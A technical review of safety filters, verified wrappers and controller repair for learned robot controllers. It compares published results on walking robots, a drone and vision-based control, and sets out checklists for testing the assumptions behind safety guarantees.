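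| Task | Filter | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Walking | Barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Walking | Barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Walking | FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| Walking after a push | None | 21.53% | 123 |
| Walking after a push | Barrier, α = 0 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Walking after a push | FAITH | 85.45% | 80 |

The robot kept 97 per cent of its unfiltered return while walking. After a push, FAITH's lead of one percentage point over the barrier filter was within sampling error. FAITH's return was lower because the robot let itself fall away from the protected area, and falling didn't count as unsafe.

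A rate of 99.95 per cent means two failures in 4,096 runs. With 95 per cent confidence, this rules out failure rates above about 0.15 per cent, but only for this network and these simulated conditions. The rate also depends on tuning. In a simpler test with a mass on a line, cutting the largest weight c to a quarter of its value reduced the share of safe runs from 100 to 0.01 per cent. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned controller has no formal guarantee, and they report no safety statistics for their demonstrations on a physical humanoid.

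In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) aim to prevent failures during training as well. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a model made up of seven networks to predict the machine's next state, and treats the model as uncertain where the networks' predictions differ. The filter learns to avoid both failures and uncertain regions, so it starts out strict and becomes more permissive as new data improve the model.

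The filter divides the possible commands with a plane and allows those on one side. For a single command between −1 and 1, the sign of the filter's output sets which side is allowed, and the size sets how strict the limit is. An output of 0.25 allows commands of −0.5 and above, while 0.75 allows only 0.5 and above. The control network's reward falls in proportion to the size of each correction. This network learns from the commands it proposed, while the prediction networks learn from the commands sent to the machine, since only those affected it.

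On a cart balancing a pole and a walking robot with 17 state variables, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the comparison methods. No training run on the cart had more than one failure. Dyna-SAuR's returns matched or exceeded those of the other safety methods, but a similar method without safety measures had higher returns on both tasks.

These counts exclude an initial data collection without safety constraints, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walking robot. On a physical robot, this could be the most dangerous phase. The filter's safety also depends on the learned model's accuracy. Eisele and colleagues checked this at sampled states of the cart and found small errors wherever the model was certain, but they don't prove a bound on the error elsewhere.

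### Repairing the controller before it runs

A designer can also correct the controller itself until a verifier accepts it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, do this for trained controllers that send one fixed command from each cell of a finite grid. Their method, ReachECO, works as follows:

1. Starting from boxes that contain all the initial states, compute boxes that contain every state the machine could reach at the next step.
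2. If a box could lead to an unsafe state, search for a different command that allows a safe continuation.
3. If there is none, go back one step and search for a safe continuation that is one step longer.
4. Combine all the changes so that each cell has one command, staying close to the original controller.
5. Resume the verification from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Verification succeeds when it reaches the chosen horizon. If all the boxes at one step lie inside those of the step before, the controller is safe forever. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method certifies is safe on the model, and that the method always terminates. The method finds a repair if the search includes the commands of some controller that can be proved safe using the boxes, and if the solver that combines the changes doesn't run out of time.

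In a cruise-control task, the method repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. Given only the definition of a collision, it took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6 per cent of the cells. When Kresse and colleagues also supplied the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2 per cent. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures, with the same information, changed 97 per cent of the cells. Repair also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

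In a docking task, one controller was safe in only 76 per cent of test runs from the starting region before it was repaired. The repair changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total, and its reward rose slightly. Another controller needed no changes. In a third task, a car had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to certify the car's controller. The possible collision may have been a rare failure that sampling missed, or a false alarm caused by boxes that were too large.

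The proof covers one controller on a model without random noise, and training that controller further invalidates the proof. The tested systems also had few state variables. A repaired controller can still run inside a wrapper that accounts for noise, where it should need fewer corrections, but the supervisor's matching test may reject many of its commands.

### Choosing a method

If the designer can't change the network, they can only make the filter more permissive, for example with a finer grid or a better fallback. If they can still train the network, they should do so through the same filter that will run in operation, with a small penalty for corrections. The network also needs access to everything the filter's decisions depend on.

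Set-valued interfaces suit tasks that the fallback can already complete, when the remaining aim is to save energy or time. Repair suits machines with few state variables and little noise, especially if the finished controller has to run without a wrapper. A learned filter is mainly for machines that are too complex for the other methods. If a simple model of the safety-critical part exists, the learned filter and its network can run together inside a proved wrapper, whose guarantee covers both.

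### Signs that the filter is doing the controller's work

The designer should log both the command the network proposes and the command the filter sends at every step, in training and in operation, because the sent commands can look excellent even if the network's proposals are useless.

| What the log shows | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Long unbroken series of corrections | The network keeps pushing against a limit | Train with the filter in place |
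| Corrections that switch on and off every few steps | Chattering | Start correcting earlier and more gently |
| The return rises during training, but the corrections don't become rarer or smaller | The network has learned to rely on the filter | Add or increase the penalty |
| Most corrections occur in a few regions | The network has a local weakness | Collect more training data there, or repair those cells |

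The designer can test the network's contribution directly by replacing its commands with random ones and keeping the filter. If the task score hardly changes, it comes mostly from the filter or fallback. In the two-car example, even random commands reached the guaranteed success rate inside the wrapper, so reaching that rate with a trained network would not be evidence of the network's skill. The designer should also run the fallback alone. The drone's hardware trials mainly show how well the fallback flies, because their acceptance rates were low.

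## Testing the assumptions on real hardware

Every guarantee so far depends on a model, and only measurements can show whether a machine behaves like its model. This section examines the four-rotor drone because it is the only machine in Zhong's 2023 thesis on the wrapper that ran outside a simulator.

### The drone study

Zhong and colleagues modelled each horizontal axis separately. Let p and v be the drone's position and velocity relative to the ground vehicle, u the drone's acceleration and a the vehicle's. With ten steps a second, the model is

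p′ = p + 0.1v + 0.005(u − a) + 0.004ς₁

v′ = v + 0.1(u − a) + 0.045ς₂

where ς₁ and ς₂ are random numbers from the standard bell curve. In a typical step, the noise therefore moves the drone by 4 millimetres and changes its speed by 4.5 centimetres per second. The real dynamics are nonlinear, but a standard technique called feedback linearisation cancels the nonlinear terms, so the commanded acceleration can enter these equations directly.

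On the east axis, the drone only had to stay within 0.5 metres of the vehicle for 600 steps. The north axis had an extra rule that if the drone came within 0.3 metres at one step, it had to be within 0.4 metres at the next and within 0.45 metres at the one after. The automaton for the east axis needs two states, and the one for the north axis needs five.

The grid covers positions up to 0.5 metres and relative velocities up to 0.4 metres per second in either direction. Cells of 0.02 by 0.02 give 2,001 states, including the sink. The designers also discretised the drone's acceleration into 25 values and the vehicle's into 12. They found a relation with an ε of 0.0674 metres and a δ of 0. Computing the fallback took about 1.2 hours for the east axis and 5.2 hours for the north on one desktop computer without parallel processing.

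The model counts any velocity above 0.4 metres per second as a failure, although the requirement includes no velocity limit. At full acceleration, the drone reaches that velocity from rest in 0.16 seconds, so the supervisor can't let the network accelerate the drone hard for more than a step or two.

During the flights, a desktop computer on the ground received the drone's state from the motion-capture system. It ran the network, the fallback and the supervisor, and sent the chosen accelerations to the drone. The vehicle drove a clover-shaped path, and the tolerated risk was 1 per cent on each axis. The simulations used the same path, with 10,000 draws of the noise.

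| Axis and setting | Met the requirement with the wrapper | Met it without | Commands accepted | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, simulation | 100% | 100% | 92.75% | 3.1 ms |
| North, simulation | 100% | 100% | 92.40% | 3.3 ms |
| East, test bed | 100% | 0% | 2.50% | 4.2 ms |
| North, test bed | 100% | 0% | 8.00% | 3.4 ms |

In simulation the network did not need the supervisor, which still rejected more than 7 per cent of its commands. Zhong and colleagues explain that the supervisor has to account for the worst thing the vehicle could do, even though this never happened.

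On the test bed, the network failed on its own and the wrapped system succeeded, so the wrapper clearly changed the outcome. But the network supplied only 15 to 48 of the 600 commands on each axis (2.5 to 8 per cent), and the fallback was in control for at least 55 seconds of the minute.

The network may have left the permitted zone because it was trained in calm air, but that doesn't necessarily explain why the supervisor rejected so many of its outputs. The acceptance rate would also be this low if the network had used up its risk budget in the first few seconds. A log of C₁, the part of the risk estimate that covers past steps, would show whether this happened.

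### Random commands and the 70 per cent

The 2022 preprint by Zhong and colleagues describes a different simulation, whose figures are easy to confuse with those above. It replaced the trained network with a controller that picked accelerations at random. The vehicle also moved at random, and each run started 0.2 metres off target with a relative velocity of 0.2 metres per second. Across 100,000 runs, the random controller met the requirement every time inside the wrapper and never without it. The supervisor accepted 70.51 per cent of the controller's commands on the east axis and 70.03 per cent on the north.

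The preprint and the 2023 paper report identical acceptance rates and decision times for the test bed, so both probably describe the same flights. However, the preprint lists the success rates for these flights as "N.A.", while the 2023 paper gives them as 100 and 0 per cent.

It may seem odd that random commands fared so much better than the trained network did in flight. The published parameters allow a rough calculation of what the matching test, which checks whether the abstract drone can follow a command, lets through. This calculation is not a result that Zhong and colleagues report. When the real and abstract states coincide, the test passes a command u if some abstract command û satisfies

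0.0296 × |u − û| ≤ 0.0674 − 0.0152

The factor 0.0296 is the gap that one unit of acceleration opens in one step, measured with the relation's matrix M, and the 0.0152 is the allowance for rounding. The two accelerations may therefore differ by up to 1.76 metres per second squared. Both papers give a limit of 0.12 on the abstract commands, so the test accepts real commands up to 1.88 out of the available 2.5, or 75 per cent of them, which is close to the observed 70 per cent.

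The agreement may be a coincidence, though, because 0.12 looks like a misprint for 1.2. The vehicle can accelerate at 0.6, so a fallback limited to 0.12 would let it escape in less than two seconds, making a 99 per cent guarantee impossible. The printed matrices also imply that the interface needs at most 1.29 of the 2.5 for its corrections, which leaves 1.21 for the abstract command.

With a limit of 1.2, the matching test passes every command when the two states coincide and starts rejecting commands only when they drift apart. If the real drone is 2 centimetres ahead of the abstract one and moving 0.1 metres per second faster, the test still passes every command that pushes it back. It passes commands that push it further ahead only up to 1.09, which is 72 per cent of the range.

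On either reading, the matching test alone could reject more than a quarter of the commands, whether or not they were dangerous. The risk test probably rejected some as well, since random flying is unsafe, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many rejections came from each test.

### What clean runs can and cannot show

If n independent runs all succeed, the violation rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. All 10,000 simulated runs of the trained network succeeded, so at that confidence its violation rate is below about 0.03 per cent. This bound applies only to one network, one vehicle path and the modelled noise. The simulator drew its noise from the same equations as the proof, so no number of simulated runs could reveal an error in those equations.

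Flights could reveal a violated assumption, but Zhong and colleagues do not say how many they made. The next table shows how little a few flights would establish.

| One-minute flights, all successful | Violation rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Confirming the drone's 99 per cent guarantee by counting successes would take 299 flights without a failure, or about five hours in the air. If one flight failed, the total would rise to 473. This is feasible for a small drone in a laboratory, but confirming a guarantee of at most one failure in a million flights would take about three million flights. The result would also apply only to the network, path and room tested, whereas the theorem is meant to hold for any network and any driving within the limits.

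A few flights are much better at refuting a guarantee than at confirming one. If the true violation rate were 1 per cent, only about one in 230 series of ten flights would have two or more failures. A designer who saw that many failures should conclude that some assumption is false.

Flights can also test the model directly. One flight is a single trial of the whole system but contains 600 trials of the model's one-step predictions. That is enough to measure the size of the noise to within about 6 per cent, and ten flights reduce the error to under 2 per cent.

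Rare events remain hard to measure. A risk of 1 per cent over a 600-step flight allows about one fatal event in 60,000 steps. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 180,000 steps without such an event, which is again 300 flights. For the extremes, the designer has to rely on physical reasoning about how large a disturbance a gust or a driver can cause.

### Eight assumptions and how to test them

| Assumption | Test | Warning sign |
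|---|---|---|
| The equations describe the machine | Predict each logged step from the one before | The average error changes with speed or command |
| The noise is independent and of the stated size | Compare the prediction errors with the model's noise | Neighbouring errors share a sign, or large errors are too common |
| The wrapper measures the full state exactly | Compare the readings with a second instrument | Neighbouring errors have opposite signs |
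| Commands take effect on time | Measure the delay from sensor reading to motion | Errors grow when the command changes sharply |
| The actuators deliver the full command range | Command the extremes with a low battery | The measured acceleration falls short of the command |
| The requirement is the right one | Ask operators to judge recorded runs | The automaton passes a run that an operator calls dangerous |
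| The fallback is safe in context | Trigger it in every place and phase of the task | The machine ends up somewhere nobody would choose |
| Nothing disables or bypasses the supervisor | Crash each component on purpose | Commands reach the machine unchecked |

**Dynamics.** The wrapper already computes the prediction errors when it copies the noise to the abstract system, so logging them adds almost no work. The log should also include the vehicle's acceleration, since the proof covers only values up to 0.6. Taking a curve with a radius of 0.4 metres at 0.5 metres per second exceeds this limit, even without hard braking.

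Small errors in the modelled size of the noise matter because the proof depends on the tails of the bell curve. If the real standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than modelled, disturbances of at least five modelled standard deviations are nearly ten times as common as the model predicts.

Gusts that depend on each other from step to step can do more damage. Ten independent gusts of typical size change the drone's speed by about 0.14 metres per second, because they partly cancel. One gust of the same strength that lasts for ten steps changes it by 0.45, which is outside the grid. The designer can test for this dependence by computing the correlation between each prediction error and the next. With 600 independent errors, the correlation should lie between about −0.08 and 0.08.

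**State measurement.** If the sensor reads a centimetre too high at a single step, the drone appears to jump forward and then back. Random sensor errors therefore tend to give consecutive prediction errors opposite signs, while lasting gusts give them the same sign. A constant offset produces no such pattern. If every position reading is 2 centimetres too low, the wrapper will allow a real distance of 0.52 metres, and only a second instrument can reveal the error.

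If the designer knows a limit on the position error, the simplest remedy is to tighten the requirement by that amount. The test of whether the two systems still match needs a separate allowance for measurement error, because it also relies on measured position and velocity.

**Timing.** Decisions on the test bed took about 4 of the 100 milliseconds available, but sending the measurement to the computer and the command to the drone adds to the delay. If a change from full acceleration in one direction to full acceleration in the other arrives 20 milliseconds late, the speed is off by 0.1 metres per second, more than twice the standard deviation of the noise. The drone also needs time to respond because it moves sideways by tilting, and an acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared requires a tilt of about 14 degrees. In the model, acceleration changes instantly.

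**Actuators.** Zhong and colleagues require the sum of the abstract command and the interface's correction to stay within the actuator limits. If the drone's abstract limit is 1.2, the largest correction, 1.29, brings the total to 2.49, just under the actuator limit of 2.5. A weak battery that delivers only 2.2 would invalidate the proof when the fallback needs its full strength.

**The requirement.** The drone's two requirements concern only horizontal distance. A drone that sank onto the roof of the vehicle would satisfy both.

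The property proved can also be weaker than the original requirement. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a safety system for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. They required that the robot "must stop immediately" when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Their verification tool cannot express time limits, so they proved only that the robot's safety program *eventually* registers a stop, a limitation they acknowledge. The robot's speed also matters, because a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared can stop within 5 centimetres only from speeds up to about 0.3 metres per second.

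In the physical tests, the robot stopped in every case, even when people moved obstacles into its path. But Benjumea and colleagues warn that stopping does not guarantee a safe state, particularly near a hazard. A robot that stops beside a strong radiation source may be damaged there, and one that stops in a doorway may block an escape route. The drone would violate its requirement if it stayed in place while the vehicle drove on. The requirement for a fallback such as stopping should therefore describe where the machine may end up and how it starts moving again.

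The supervisor's guarantee covers any command the network sends, but it assumes that the network cannot alter the supervisor's memory or use up its computing time. In *Safe-ROS*, the safety program shares a laser scanner and a computer with the navigation software it oversees, although the designers intend to separate them. A dirty scanner could therefore leave both without reliable readings. The drone's network and supervisor also ran on the same computer.

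*Safe-ROS* proves that a small program correctly forwards navigation commands unless it has received a request to stop. But if the safety program that sends these requests crashes silently, every command goes through. It is safer to block commands unless the supervisor has approved them within the last time step, and to let the fallback or an independent emergency system take over.

### Cameras

The assumption that the state is measured exactly is hardest to justify when the state is estimated from camera images. No simple equation gives the image for each state, because the image also depends on light, weather and other objects in view. Errors in the estimated state are rarely independent, since low sun that blinds the camera in one frame will also blind it in the next. The errors also change with the surroundings, so an error model built at one site may fail at another.

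Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address the change of surroundings. They record how often the vision system reports each wrong position and build an interval model from these counts. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of meeting the requirement, 1 − β. Because the model is learned from data, this bound holds with confidence 1 − α. They then collect new data at the place of deployment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the vision system's true error rates there lie within the model's intervals. This gives a nested guarantee that the model fits the new place with probability 1 − γ and that, if it does, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

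The method was tested on a simulated agent that had to reach a target despite noisy estimates of the target's position. The next table compares data from the original environment with data from environments that shifted these estimates.

| Environment | Success rate | Probability that the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, four data sets | 100% | 65 to 78% |
| Estimates shifted by 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
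| Estimates shifted by 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly say whether the model still applied, and those are the cases where a designer would most need help.

The figures of 65 to 78 per cent are also more optimistic than they appear. The method calculates a separate probability for each cell of the state space and reports the median, but the guarantee requires the model to fit in every cell that matters. If the figure were 78 per cent in each of the 576 cells, the probability that the model fits in all of them would be practically zero. The median can help detect changed conditions, but it cannot be used as the theorem's 1 − γ.

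In a second test, a vision network estimated the mountain car's position from noisy pictures. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal was 99.91 per cent from two reported starting states. In one, the car was already moving at top speed and was only about four steps from the goal. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the method's main limitation. Their model also draws new image noise at every step, so it doesn't cover glare that lasts for several steps.

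Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, treat the surroundings as an opponent instead. They train an image generator that takes a state and ten further numbers, which stand for things like lighting and road texture. For each of N sampled starting states, a verifier then checks that the controller stays safe for K steps whatever the ten numbers are. Because the worst case applies at every step, lasting glare is no problem as long as the generator can produce it. The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because only the starting state is random. If the verifier succeeds for a share s of the samples, then with confidence 1 − α

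P(safe for K steps) ≥ s − √(ln(2/α) / 2N)

With the 2,000 starting states in the experiments and 95 per cent confidence, this formula cannot guarantee more than about 97 per cent, even if every sample passes. In that case, an exact binomial bound would give 99.85 per cent from the same data.

The main difficulty is the theorem's assumption that, for every state and every environment, some setting of the generator's ten numbers produces an image within a fixed distance of what the real camera would see. No finite set of pictures can establish this. For a physical model car on a miniature road, Ma and colleagues adapted a generator from a driving simulator with 400 labelled images. They kept verification manageable by using greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. The guarantee also covers only one trained controller, which must be verified again after any retraining.

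A wrapper can avoid part of this problem if its supervisor measures the state without a camera, for example with radio beacons or a laser scanner. If the supervisor must rely on the same camera, the designer needs a bound on the camera's errors, and the guarantee holds only if the errors stay within that bound.

### Questions to ask of a published guarantee

1. **What exactly counts as a violation, and for how long does the bound hold?** The drone's bound covers horizontal distance for one minute and says nothing about height.
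2. **Which starting states does it cover?** A bound for a drone directly above the vehicle may not hold for one near the edge of the permitted zone.
3. **Which controller does the proof cover?** It may be the fallback alone, one trained network or any network. If the claim is any network, the supervisor's rule must limit the total risk and not only the risk of each accepted command.
4. **Which disturbances are worst-case and which are random?** For the random ones, the source should give the measured size and the evidence that they are independent.
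5. **Where does the supervisor get the state?** If the answer is a motion-capture system, the result does not carry over to a machine outdoors.
6. **How much of the bound rests on sampled data?** The confidence should stand beside the probability, along with the conditions under which people collected the data.
7. **How many hardware runs were there, and what varied between them?** "100 per cent" may mean one flight.
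8. **How much did the network do on the real machine?** The answer needs the acceptance rate in operation and a comparison with the fallback alone.
9. **What happens when the guarantee ends?** This includes the end of the horizon, a lost match between the two systems and a crashed supervisor.
10. **Can a reader reproduce the numbers?** A few lines of arithmetic on the drone's published matrices were enough to cast doubt on the printed command limit.
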